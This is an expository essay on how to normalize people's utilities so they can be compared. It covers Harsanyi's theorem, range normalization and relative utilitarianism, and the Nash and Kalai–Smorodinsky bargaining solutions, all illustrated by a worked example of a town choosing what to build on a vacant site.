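# Best and worst attainable outcomes as anchors for comparing people's utilities

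## Why utilities need a common scale

A utility function represents one person's preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for the outcomes she likes better. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe how a person chooses when the results of her choice are uncertain. Many of them also want to combine several people's functions to find the option that does the most good overall or a compromise that treats everyone fairly. But a person's preferences determine the order and relative spacing of her outcomes, not the size of her unit. An arbitrator who knew everything about two people's preferences would still not know whether one unit of the first person's utility counts for as much as one unit of the second's.

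A normalization is a rule for choosing the units of each person's utility. One family of rules sets each person's scale by the best and worst outcomes she could get. Another uses the spread of her utilities over a set of options. The choice of rule can change the result of a comparison even when nobody's preferences change.

A town has one vacant site and two residents, Ana and Ben. It can build a park, a library or a pool, or build nothing. A fourth possible use, X, is a toxic dump, which nobody proposes.

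| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Library | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| Pool | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing built | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| X (toxic dump) | −90 | 0 | −90 |

Ana prefers an empty site to the pool, but plain addition picks the pool because Ben's numbers for the three projects go up to 100 while Ana's only go up to 10. Whether that gap reflects a real difference between Ana and Ben depends on where the numbers come from.

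### Utility from lotteries

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utility had a numerical size. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, her choices show how she ranks the drinks, and any numbers in that order fit her choices equally well. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty show more than a ranking. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in a 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. *Preference*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, explains their method step by step.

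To measure Ana's utilities, we pick two outcomes she does not rank equally and give them any two numbers, with the larger going to the one she prefers. Here the pool gets 0 and the park gets 10. To place the library, we offer her a choice between the library for certain and a lottery that yields the park with probability *p* and the pool otherwise, and vary *p* until she is indifferent. This happens at *p* = 0.7, so the library's utility is the lottery's expected utility, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. She is also indifferent between an empty site and a lottery with a 40% chance of the park, so the empty site gets 4. For Ben, who prefers the pool, we set the pool at 100 and the park at 0. He is indifferent between the library and a fair coin toss between pool and park, so his utility for the library is 50.

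Outcomes beyond the two starting points need one more step. Ana thinks the dump is far worse than the pool, so we ask how much risk of the dump she would accept for a chance at the park instead of the pool. She is indifferent between the pool for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the park and a 10% chance of the dump. The lottery's expected utility must therefore equal the pool's utility of 0. Since the park's utility is 10, the dump's must be −90 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0).

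The method works if and only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, which *Preference* lists as five:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C lies above B and another lies below it.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a chance of A at least as much as the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
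- Reduction: only the final probabilities matter to her, however many stages the lottery has.

Real people break some of these conditions, and for them the numbers are at best an approximation.

Only the two starting numbers were arbitrary. Suppose someone else measures Ana's utilities and starts with 40 for the pool and 60 for the park. Ana is still indifferent at 70%, so the library now gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. Each new number is twice the old one plus 40. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive the general formula, in which a change of endpoints multiplies every utility by a positive constant and adds a constant. Mathematicians call replacing *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is greater than 0, a positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, since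 the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Ratios between differences are the same on every scale, so the step from pool to library is always worth 7/3 as much to Ana as the step from library to park.

### Addition needs a common unit

If we replace each person *i*'s utilities *uᵢ* with *aᵢuᵢ* + *bᵢ*, the total for an option *x* becomes the sum of the terms *aᵢuᵢ(x)* plus the sum of all the *bᵢ*. The second sum is the same for every option, so it cannot change which option has the greatest total. For example, if we add 1,000 to all of Ana's numbers, the three projects score 1,010, 1,057 and 1,100, and the pool still leads the library by 43.

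Multiplying one person's utilities, however, can change which option wins. If Ana's numbers are all multiplied by a positive number *k*, the park scores 10*k*, the library 7*k* + 50 and the pool 100. The pool wins if *k* is below 50/7 (about 7.1), the library wins if *k* is between 50/7 and 50/3 (about 16.7), and the park wins if *k* is higher. Ana's ranking and her attitude to every lottery are the same for every value of *k*. The pool therefore wins in the table only because of the arbitrary choice to write 10 for Ana's park and 100 for Ben's pool.

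In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes between comparing utility differences and comparing utility levels. A utilitarian who maximizes the sum of utilities has to compare differences across people, which requires everyone's utilities to be in the same units but not to have comparable zero points. A follower of John Rawls judges a society by its worst-off members, so he has to compare levels to identify them. Most everyday comparisons concern differences. For example, someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert doesn't need to know which friend is happiest.

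### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

Why add at all? The best-known argument comes from Harsanyi's 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a precise version of the result. There is a finite set of outcomes, and everyone has preferences over all lotteries on them. So does a social observer, who ranks the lotteries on behalf of society. The theorem makes three assumptions. All these preferences, the observer's included, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The observer respects unanimity: if everyone likes lottery *p* at least as much as *q*, so does the observer, and if in addition someone strictly prefers *p*, the observer does too. (This is the Pareto condition.) And for each person there is some pair of lotteries between which she alone is not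 indifferent. It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

*v₀(p)* = *w₁v₁(p)* + … + *wₙvₙ(p)* + *c*,

with every weight positive, and unique once someone has chosen the utility functions. Without the last assumption a weighted sum still results, but its weights are no longer unique and some may be zero or negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to show where the addition comes from. Two people who are to receive fruit both like bananas best and coconuts least, but the first is fond of apples and the second of strawberries. Moral value is set at 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. There are two possible coin tosses. In one, heads gives the first person an apple and the second a strawberry, and tails gives both coconuts. In the other, heads gives the first an apple and the second a coconut, and tails gives the first a coconut and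 the second a strawberry. In both tosses, each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they are fond of or a coconut, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. Since moral value obeys expected utility, the value of giving the apple and the strawberry must equal the value of giving the apple alone plus the value of giving the strawberry alone, where the other person gets a coconut.

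The value of the apple alone is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the apple eater's own utility for an apple, on a scale from coconut to banana, and *w* is the moral value of giving that person a banana and the other a coconut. The strawberry's value is calculated the same way, with a weight *v*. The two weights must add up to 1, because giving both people bananas has a value of 1. How to divide that 1 between them is a moral judgement that the proof takes as an input.

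In the town, an observer who weights Ana's and Ben's numbers in the table 1 to 1 will choose the pool. If she weights them 10 to 1 she will choose the library, and at 20 to 1 the park. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions each time. Insisting on equal weights doesn't settle the choice until the scales are fixed, because weighting these numbers 10 to 1 gives the same social ranking as multiplying Ana's numbers by ten and weighting the results 1 to 1. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes the general point that, within expected utility theory, no one can separate a person's weight from her utility by observation. Mononen finds that the two can often be separated when preferences depart from that theory.

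Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between people. Broome held that it does, and Jeffrey held that the comparisons can be derived from a social ranking already judged fair. Nebel rejects both views because he thinks the quantities in the sum are contributions to moral value, with the weights already applied, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. On all three views, the axioms alone do not supply the weights.

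As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall, Amartya Sen separately objected that Harsanyi's theorems have hardly any bearing on utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe a person's attitude to risk, and her well-being could be a nonlinear function of them. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Total utility is then about 4.5 if two people have five units of well-being each, but about 3.2 if one has ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities would in that case favour the worse off, which classical utilitarianism does not do. The objection seems correct as far as it goes, so even with a perfect choice of units, treating the sum of these utilities as a sum of well-being would need a further argument.

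### Best and worst among which options?

Karni and Weymark answer Sen with an openly normative judgment that, for comparing people, the strength of a person's preference should be measured against her own best and worst outcomes. They accept that this treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Their measure leads to relative utilitarianism, which adds people's utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. Their model assumes a fixed, finite list of outcomes, but in practice somebody has to decide which outcomes belong on it.

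The usual starting point is the feasible set, which consists of the options that can be carried out and lotteries over them. For the town, the options are the three projects and the empty site. The town could presumably also run a dump, in which case X belongs in the set whether or not anyone wants it.

Often the options are policies, which are rules that specify what an agent does in every situation it may meet. For example, "Build the park if the bid comes in under budget, and otherwise build the library" is a policy. If the two cases are equally likely, it is worth 8.5 to Ana and 25 to Ben. An agent that may meet twenty situations, with two possible actions in each, has more than a million possible policies, and an AI system in general use has far too many to list.

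The ideal point is the list of each person's highest attainable utility, taken separately. Here it is 10 for Ana, from the park, and 100 for Ben, from the pool. No single option gives both people their maximum, as is usual when interests conflict. The ideal point is used to measure how far each person has got toward their maximum, most directly in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rule from bargaining theory.

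The lower anchor is the outcome or value set to 0 on a person's scale. Ana's could be the pool (0), the empty site (4) or the dump (−90), while Ben's utility is 0 for the park, the empty site and the dump. Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change how their sums rank the outcomes, but the choice of lower anchor does matter if the distance between the anchors becomes the new unit. For Ana, that distance is 10, 6 or 100, depending on the lower anchor.

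### What a common scale is for

People who propose a normalization can have different aims. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories when one is unsure which is true, but it explains the aims using people as the example.

One aim of a common scale is to state a fact. A scale that sets Ana's gain from pool to park equal to Ben's gain from park to pool is then a claim that the two gains really are the same size. Harsanyi thought that such facts exist and that people routinely estimate them. He supposed that a single function gives anyone's utility from their circumstances and the psychological traits that explain their tastes. Nobody knows this function well, and he expected large errors about people from unfamiliar backgrounds, but even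 a wrong estimate can be meaningful. He conceded that some cases are hard. For example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. A normalization with this aim must fit the evidence. If Ana would forget the loss of the park in a week and Ben would miss the pool for years, a scale that equates their gains is mistaken.

A common scale can also aim at fairness, whatever the true comparison between people's utilities may be. The standard worry is the "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so intense that he gets his way whenever utilities are added. An arbitrator might grant that Ben cares ten times as much as Ana but scale his numbers down before adding, so that he doesn't decide every outcome. Evidence that Ben cares more would not refute her, since she already accepts it. A critic would have to argue that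 it is unfair to discount a real loss. The fairness aim is easier to defend for people than for moral theories because, according to an objection the paper considers, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

The remaining aim is to reach agreement when there is no true comparison to find. Suppose that "Ben cares more than Ana" is neither true nor false. The town still has to build something, and both residents can accept a common scale as a way to decide. Range voting, in which voters score every candidate between the same two limits and the highest total wins, can be understood this way. Even then, Harsanyi's theorem implies that anyone who ranks the town's options in line with his axioms acts as if she had compared Ana's utilities with Ben's.

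Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no position on which aim is right. An objection to using a scale for one aim may therefore not apply when it is used for another. For example, Ben can accept a scale as the terms of a deal with Ana and still deny that it measures how much either of them cares.

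## Range normalization and relative utilitarianism

Range normalization sets a person's scale by the worst and best she could get. If *min* and *max* are her lowest and highest utilities over the feasible set, an option *x* gets the score

(*u(x)* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*).

Her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. If someone replaces *u* with *au* + *b*, the arbitrary constants cancel out, *b* in the subtractions and *a* in the division. Her score for *x* is also the probability that would make her indifferent between getting *x* for certain and a gamble that gives her best option with that probability and her worst otherwise. For Ana and the library, that probability is 0.7.

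Relative utilitarianism adds these scores and picks the option with the greatest total. In the town without the toxic dump, Ana's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 100, which gives these scores:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Library | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Pool | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing built | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The library wins, although the pool won when we added the original numbers. Each score equals *u(x)*/(*max* − *min*) minus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, so the rule adds people's original utilities after weighting each person's by 1/(*max* − *min*). Ana's weight is 1/10 and Ben's is 1/100, the same ten-to-one ratio at which Harsanyi's observer chose the library.

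The formula is undefined for someone who is indifferent between all the options, because her range is zero. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, leaves such people out of the sum. If there are only two options, everyone else gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the totals are vote counts and relative utilitarianism is the same as majority rule. Dhillon therefore presents relative utilitarianism as close to a generalization of May's theorem, which characterizes majority rule, to more than two options.

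In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow credited the philosopher Abraham Kaplan with suggesting that each person's utility be set to 1 for their best conceivable alternative and 0 for their worst, then added up. Arrow objected that an option everybody ranks last could then affect the result. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the same method in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, and the mathematician John Isbell wrote about it in 1959. The name "relative utilitarianism" came later, from work by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens in the 1990s.

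### What the axioms add to Harsanyi's theorem

Several economists have looked for conditions that, added to Harsanyi's, would leave only the weights 1/(*max* − *min*).

Karni and Weymark need just one, which they call impartiality. It requires society to be indifferent between lotteries *p* and *q* when one person prefers *p*, another prefers *q* equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength of preference by the difference between range-normalized scores. In the town, Ana prefers the park to the pool by 1.0 and Ben prefers the pool to the park by 1.0, so the park and the pool must be equally good. In the original numbers, 10 times Ana's weight must equal 100 times Ben's, so this one comparison sets Ana's weight at ten times Ben's. With those weights, the library ranks above both. In a larger group, Harsanyi's assumption that each person has some pair of lotteries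 that only she cares about guarantees that such a comparison exists for any two people.

Few people would deny that equal and opposite claims should balance, but the result depends mostly on how the strength of a claim is measured. Karni and Weymark ask why they should not use, say, the square root of one person's utility difference and the cube of another's. They offer three answers. Probability is a natural measure of how much someone wants something. It makes calculation easy, since the utilities of sure outcomes determine the utility of every lottery. And if two opposed claims are equal, they stay equal when a lottery shrinks both stakes in the same proportion. They concede that all three answers are contentious. The third rules out square roots and cubes, but it doesn't rule out counting all of one person's differences double, because equal claims would still stay equal when the stakes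 shrink. To exclude that, they need their moral judgment that everyone's range counts equally. Here they follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who held in 1938 that equal capacity for satisfaction is an ethical postulate and not a scientific finding. They don't claim to have given a compelling argument for using the rule.

Karni had already reached the same rule in 1998 by comparing levels of utility. In that model, as Karni and Weymark explain, each person can receive a separate lottery. Karni assumes that two people are equally well off if each has the same chance of their own best outcome and otherwise gets their own worst. Suppose one arrangement gives Ana an 80% chance of her best outcome and Ben a 30% chance of his, and another swaps these chances. An impartial observer must be indifferent between the two, so she must give both people's range-normalized utilities the same weight. This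 argument doesn't require measuring how strong preferences are, but it does require the premise that one person's best outcome is as good as another's, and one person's worst as bad as another's.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) start instead from how a social ranking should respond when people's preferences change. They consider a planner's choices across many combinations of individual preferences. These choices reveal an exchange rate between any two people, which for a relative utilitarian is always one to one. If Ben's chance of getting his best option instead of his worst rises by one percentage point, the planner will accept a fall of up to one point in Ana's chance of getting her best instead of her worst. Börgers and Choo assume that the planner obeys the expected utility axioms and the Pareto condition, and derive the one-to-one rate from three more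 axioms.

The first is separability. The exchange rate between Ana and Ben may depend on their own preferences but not on anyone else's, so the planner cannot, for example, give a person extra weight because her tastes are unusual in the town. Each person's weight therefore depends only on her own preferences.

The next axiom, invariance, applies to redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is one that everyone considers exactly as good. If a person changes her mind about a redundant option and it remains redundant, the exchange rates must stay the same. Suppose Ana's utility for the library drops from 7 to 3, while the park and the pool remain her best and worst options. Her weight doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so we can work it out as if everyone else were indifferent between the three projects. The library is then redundant before and after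 the change, because some lottery over the park and the pool matches it for everyone, so Ana's weight on the 0-to-1 scale cannot change. A chain of such small changes leads from any preference to any other that the model allows, so her weight is the same whatever she prefers. A planner who gave less weight to people with "bad taste" would violate this axiom.

Anonymity finishes the proof. If it makes no difference who holds which preferences, these fixed weights must be equal for everyone.

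Only the endpoints matter because of the invariance axiom. A scale based on the spread of all Ana's utilities would change her unit when her utility for the library fell from 7 to 3. Someone who thinks that Ana's view of the middling options affects how much she has at stake should therefore reject the axiom. Börgers and Choo don't try to persuade such a person. They treat the axioms as a possible description of how a planner behaves and leave aside whether a planner ought to behave that way. Their theorem requires at least three people, no two of them with identical preferences, and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't apply to the town, which has two residents and four options.

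The best-known axiomatization is in Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). They weaken the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. One of these conditions is that the social choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. But if preferences are our only evidence, we cannot tell whether Ana's preference for the park over the pool is stronger than Ben's for the pool over the park without looking at how each of them compares both with something else. Dhillon and Mertens therefore let other options count, except redundant ones. They use a weak monotonicity axiom and continuity where Börgers and Choo use separability. Continuity requires, roughly, that small changes in preferences have small effects. According to Börgers and Choo, without it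 a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences.

The continuity axiom has to be intricate, because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the ordinary sense. Börgers and Choo show this with three options that one person scores at 1, 0.5 + *e* and 0 and another at 0, 0.5 − *e*/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + *e*/2 and 1. For any positive *e*, society strictly prefers the middle option and is indifferent between the other two, but when *e* is zero, it is indifferent among all three.

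Dhillon saw no clear ethical meaning in continuity and tried to replace it with Extended Pareto. This axiom assigns a preference to each of two groups that make up society. If both groups like *p* at least as much as *q*, society must too. She published her axiomatization in 1998, but in 2017 Börgers and Choo published a counterexample to a result it relies on. The errors affect both the statement and the proof of her main theorem, and in 2024 Karni and Weymark still considered it an open question whether the axiomatization is correct. Extended Pareto implies separability, so Börgers and Choo's theorem makes Dhillon's approach work for a restricted set of preferences. Börgers and Choo do not know of a natural axiomatization that covers all preferences.

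### Hausman's zero-one argument

Defenders of range normalization usually call it fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that on one theory of well-being it is correct, and used this conclusion to attack the theory.

The theory holds that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world is as she prefers it, whatever she feels about it. To compare two people's welfare, we would have to compare how far each one's preferences are satisfied. If all we have is their rankings, Hausman thinks we can distinguish only three positions, the top, the bottom and everything in between. Counting the options above and below a person's position doesn't help, because we can divide the possibilities into options in many ways, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many options on either side of any intermediate position.

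Utilities from lotteries give us distances as well as an order, but this helps only if the utility function has an upper and a lower bound, since without bounds the distance to the top is infinite for everyone. For bounded utilities, Hausman argues that the zero-one rule is the only correct comparison. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings. Neither has any preferences satisfied, so Jill's preferences can't be less satisfied than Ira's. Anyone who insists that her bottom is lower must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as pain. The same argument applies at the top, where both have everything they want.

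He supports this with a case in which Jill's preferences change. Suppose she is at the top of her ranking, her preferences become identical to Ira's, and she is at the top of the new ranking too. She is as well off as before, judged by her own preferences. But if Ira's top were higher than Jill's old top, she would now be better off, since she has reached his. That would be a contradiction. The argument is valid, but it assumes that a person who stays at the top through a change of preferences stays equally well off, and someone who thinks one person's top can be higher than another's has no reason to grant this.

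Even if the argument works, it doesn't justify the calculation for the town. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, and he distinguishes it from a scale based on the best and worst feasible options. Ana can surely imagine better things than a park. He accepts the awkward consequence that someone who is good at imagining bliss comes out worse off than her neighbour in the same circumstances, while someone who is good at imagining misery comes out better off.

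Hausman blames the preference theory for results like this. Someone who has fulfilled all her modest hopes would be at the top of her scale, and someone with extravagant dreams and a comfortable life might be far lower on his, yet few people would judge that she is much better off. He concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. He thinks this holds, if less obviously, even when we count only the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. Economists sometimes reply that preference satisfaction is just a convenient proxy for welfare. Hausman answers that it is too hard to measure to be a good proxy, and that the economists would still have to explain what it is a proxy for.

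Ruth Weintraub (1996) replied in a note under the same title. She holds that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She also questions his demand that a theory of well-being yield ethically acceptable comparisons, since other plausible theories of the good might not meet it either. Even if Hausman is right on both points, his argument would be of little use to a relative utilitarian who wants to promote welfare, because it establishes the scale as a measure of something that Hausman thinks is not welfare.

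### Other scales and hopeless wishes

If the rule is instead supposed to be fair, its defenders have to explain why this scale is fairer than others. Amartya Sen raised this problem in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), noting that we could also set each person's worst option to 0 and choose her unit so that the utilities of all her options add up to 1. This treats everyone's average as equal, rather than everyone's maximum as range normalization does, and it is hard to see why one would be less fair than the other.

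The two can give different results for the town. Ana's utilities for the four options add up to 21 and Ben's to 150. The library scores 7/21 + 50/150 on Sen's scale, or about 0.67, and the pool scores 100/150, also about 0.67. The park scores 0.48. So the library's clear win becomes a tie with the pool, even though Ana's and Ben's utilities are the same as before. Ben would be better off with a coin toss between the pool and the library than with the library for certain, so he has a reason to prefer Sen's scale.

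A good reply to this alternative is that it reacts to duplicate options. Suppose the council lists two almost identical designs for the park. Ana's total rises from 21 to 31, the library's share of it shrinks, and the pool wins outright. Range normalization doesn't react to duplicates because they don't change anyone's best or worst outcome. The invariance axiom excludes Sen's scale for a similar reason, since a change of mind about one middling option would change a person's unit. But this reply appeals to something beyond fairness, and it doesn't rule out every other scale. Sen's charge therefore seems right in the limited sense that wanting to treat people equally is not enough to single out range normalization.

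The case is harder when two people differ only in one strong wish that nobody can fulfil. Cleo moves to the town. She and Ana make the same choices between all lotteries over the four options, but Cleo also longs for the return of an extinct local butterfly, which matters nine times as much to her as having the park instead of the pool. If we measure her range over the town's four options, her scores are the same as Ana's, and the totals are 2.0 for the park, 1.9 for the library and 1.0 for the pool. If we measure it over everything she can conceive of, her best outcome is the park with the butterfly, which lies 100 units above the pool without it. Her score is then only 0.1 for the park and 0.07 for the library. The totals become 1.1 for the park, 1.27 for the library and 1.0 for the pool, so Cleo loses the park to the library because of a wish that no decision of the town could affect.

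This result may be defensible as a claim about how well off Cleo is, because her preferences will be mostly unsatisfied whatever the town builds and a park takes her only a tenth of the way to what she wants. But relative utilitarianism adds up gains, so the fact that makes Cleo badly off also makes her gains count for less. A follower of Rawls who used this scale to find the worst-off resident would give Cleo priority over Ana.

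Most people who use the rule for practical decisions would measure the range over the feasible set instead, so that people who make the same choices about everything attainable get the same weight. This works even if the wish has a small chance of coming true, as long as we evaluate policies by their expected utility. Suppose some policy gives the butterfly a one-in-a-million chance of returning. This adds at most 90 millionths of a unit to Cleo's maximum, so her weight hardly changes. But if we set her maximum at the best outcome with any chance of happening, her weight falls back to a tenth of Ana's.

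Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, characterize one rule that normalizes over the feasible options and another that normalizes over all possible options. Which rule follows from the axioms depends on which of Arrow's conditions we relax. Normalizing over the feasible options excludes Cleo's butterfly but not the toxic dump, which the town could build even though nobody wants it.

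### The incentive to exaggerate

So far we have taken everyone's utilities as known. If the town has to ask residents for them, some may have a reason to lie. Ben gains nothing by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, because range normalization cancels the factor of ten. But if he inflates only his number for the pool, his score for the library falls while his score for the pool stays at 1.

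The scores in the middle are less safe from strategic voting. Suppose the town holds a range vote with scores from 0 to 1, and Ana, Ben and Cleo start with their honest scores over the feasible options. The park beats the library by 2.0 to 1.9, and Ben gets the result he likes least. If he raises his score for the library from 0.5 to 1, its total rises to 2.4 and it wins, which is worth 50 to him instead of 0. Ana can respond by cutting her score for the library from 0.7 to 0, which lowers its total to 1.7, and the park wins again. If Cleo protects the park in the same way, the ballots contain only zeros and ones for the three projects. The range vote has then turned into approval voting, in which voters mark the options they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins.

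The same thing tends to happen in large elections. A single voter changes an option's chance of winning roughly in proportion to the score she gives it. If a slightly higher score serves her interests, the highest possible score serves them better, so her best ballot uses only the highest and lowest scores. Which options she should score highest depends on how she expects others to vote. Ana should give the library a 1 if she fears that the pool will win, but a 0 if she expects a close race between the park and the library.

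Exaggeration matters because the rule needs middle scores to find compromises. When Ana and Ben were the only residents, the library won because it gave Ana 70% and Ben 50% of what they could hope for. A ballot of only zeros and ones cannot record those scores. Exaggeration also favours people who know how to do it. In the three-person vote, Ben wins if he exaggerates and the others are honest.

A defender of range voting can answer that the worst case is not very bad, since approval voting is itself a respectable method, and that nearly every alternative has some version of this problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting procedure that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible results either has a dictator or sometimes leaves a voter with no ballot that is best whatever the others do. This weakens the objection that range voting is open to strategy at all, but other methods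 may still offer weaker incentives or do less harm when people vote strategically. Variance normalization is one candidate, because a voter who pushes all her scores to the extremes increases their variance and so shrinks her own unit. The argument that this makes honesty the best policy assumes that voters agree on how likely each option is to win, which real voters often don't.

Another possibility is to infer people's utilities from their behaviour instead of asking them. People who know how the scale works would still have an incentive to influence it, and can do so by changing how they behave. In principle, they could even gain by changing their preferences, because someone who sincerely comes to see every option as either wonderful or worthless has more influence under range normalization than someone with moderate views.

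## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Relative utilitarianism lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. In the town, it picks the library, which gives Ana 70% of what she could hope for but Ben only 50%. An arbitrator who thinks their claims are equal might want to give both the same percentage, as high as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does this. Howard Raiffa proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle disputes. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived it from four axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

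Let *u₁* and *u₂* be two people's utilities, *d₁* and *d₂* their lower anchors, and *M₁* and *M₂* their highest attainable utilities, which together make up the ideal point. The solution is the Pareto-efficient outcome at which

(*u₁* − *d₁*) / (*M₁* − *d₁*) = (*u₂* − *d₂*) / (*M₂* − *d₂*).

Each side of the equation is the fraction of one person's possible gain that they get. Bargaining theorists usually place *d* at the disagreement point. They calculate *M* using only outcomes that leave nobody below *d*, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. For now, we will use (0, 0) as the lower anchor, which combines Ana's utility for the pool with Ben's for the park, though other anchors can give different results.

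The solution can be drawn on a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Every option is a point, and every lottery between two options lies on the straight line joining them. The efficient outcomes run from the park at (10, 0) to the library at (7, 50), and from there to the pool at (0, 100). The ideal point, (10, 100), lies outside the feasible set. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to the ideal point gives Ana and Ben equal fractions of their highest attainable utilities, and the solution is the last feasible point on that line.

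The line crosses the frontier between the library and the pool. A lottery that yields the library with probability *q* and the pool otherwise gives Ana 0.7*q* of her possible gain and Ben 1 − 0.5*q* of his. These shares are equal when *q* is 5/6. So the town should build the library with probability 5/6 and the pool with probability 1/6, which gives each of them 7/12 of their possible gain, or about 58%. In the original numbers, Ana expects 5.8 and Ben 58.3.

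### Nash's independence axiom

The title of Kalai and Smorodinsky's article refers to a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash's rule picks the outcome with the greatest product of gains, (*u₁* − *d₁*)(*u₂* − *d₂*). In the town, it picks the library for certain, because its product is 7 × 50 = 350 and no lottery has a greater one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery has a product of about 340.

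Nash proved that only his rule satisfies these four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a positive affine transformation of someone's utilities doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but the chosen outcome is still available, the choice stays the same.

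Kıbrıs explains that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule grew out of a dispute about the independence axiom, whose critics doubted that unchosen options are irrelevant. Those options can show how much each person had to give up. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) gives an example where this matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, one option gives the first person 1 and the second 0, another does the reverse, and a third gives the first person 0.5 and the second 1. Nash's rule picks the third option, so the second person concedes nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people 2/3. Steinerberger proves that the two rules' outcomes are never further apart than this in a two-person problem with both scales set from 0 to 1.

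Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that if the feasible set grows while the lower anchor and one person's maximum stay the same, the other person doesn't end up with less than before.

Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose an architect finds a way to fit a small garden around the pool, which is worth 5 to Ana and 90 to Ben. Neither resident's maximum changes, and for any given utility for Ben, Ana can now get at least as much as before. But the new design's product of gains is 450, so Nash's rule switches from the library to the new design, and Ana's utility drops from 7 to 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes a lottery with a 5/7 chance of the new design and a 2/7 chance of the park. This gives each resident 9/14 (64%) of their maximum possible gain, up from 58%.

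The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in turn violates independence. If, with the original projects, the council forbids any lottery that gives the pool more than a 1/6 chance, the lottery that the rule had picked is still allowed, but Ben's maximum falls from 100 to 58.3. If the lower anchor stays at (0, 0), the rule now mixes the library with the park, and Ben's expected utility drops from 58.3 to 43.2. Nash's rule still picks the library. Ben can fairly ask why he should lose so much when the council has banned only lotteries that the arbitrator had already passed over. The best reply is that those lotteries supported his claim by showing how much he could have had. This reply is convincing only if a person's best attainable outcome measures what she can fairly claim, and every scale anchored at the ideal point depends on that premise.

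### Why only one point satisfies the axioms

We can use the town example to show how the proof works. By scale invariance, we can rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so that the park is at (1, 0) and the pool is at (0, 1). We leave out the library for now and treat the lottery from the previous example as a single option at (7/12, 7/12). We also add an outcome at (0, 0), where both residents get nothing.

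This smaller set is unchanged if Ana and Ben swap places, so by symmetry they must get equal utilities, and efficiency then selects (7/12, 7/12). Putting the library back enlarges the set but leaves both maxima at 1, so by individual monotonicity neither resident may get less than 7/12. No outcome in the full set gives one of them more than 7/12 without giving the other less, so the solution must still be (7/12, 7/12).

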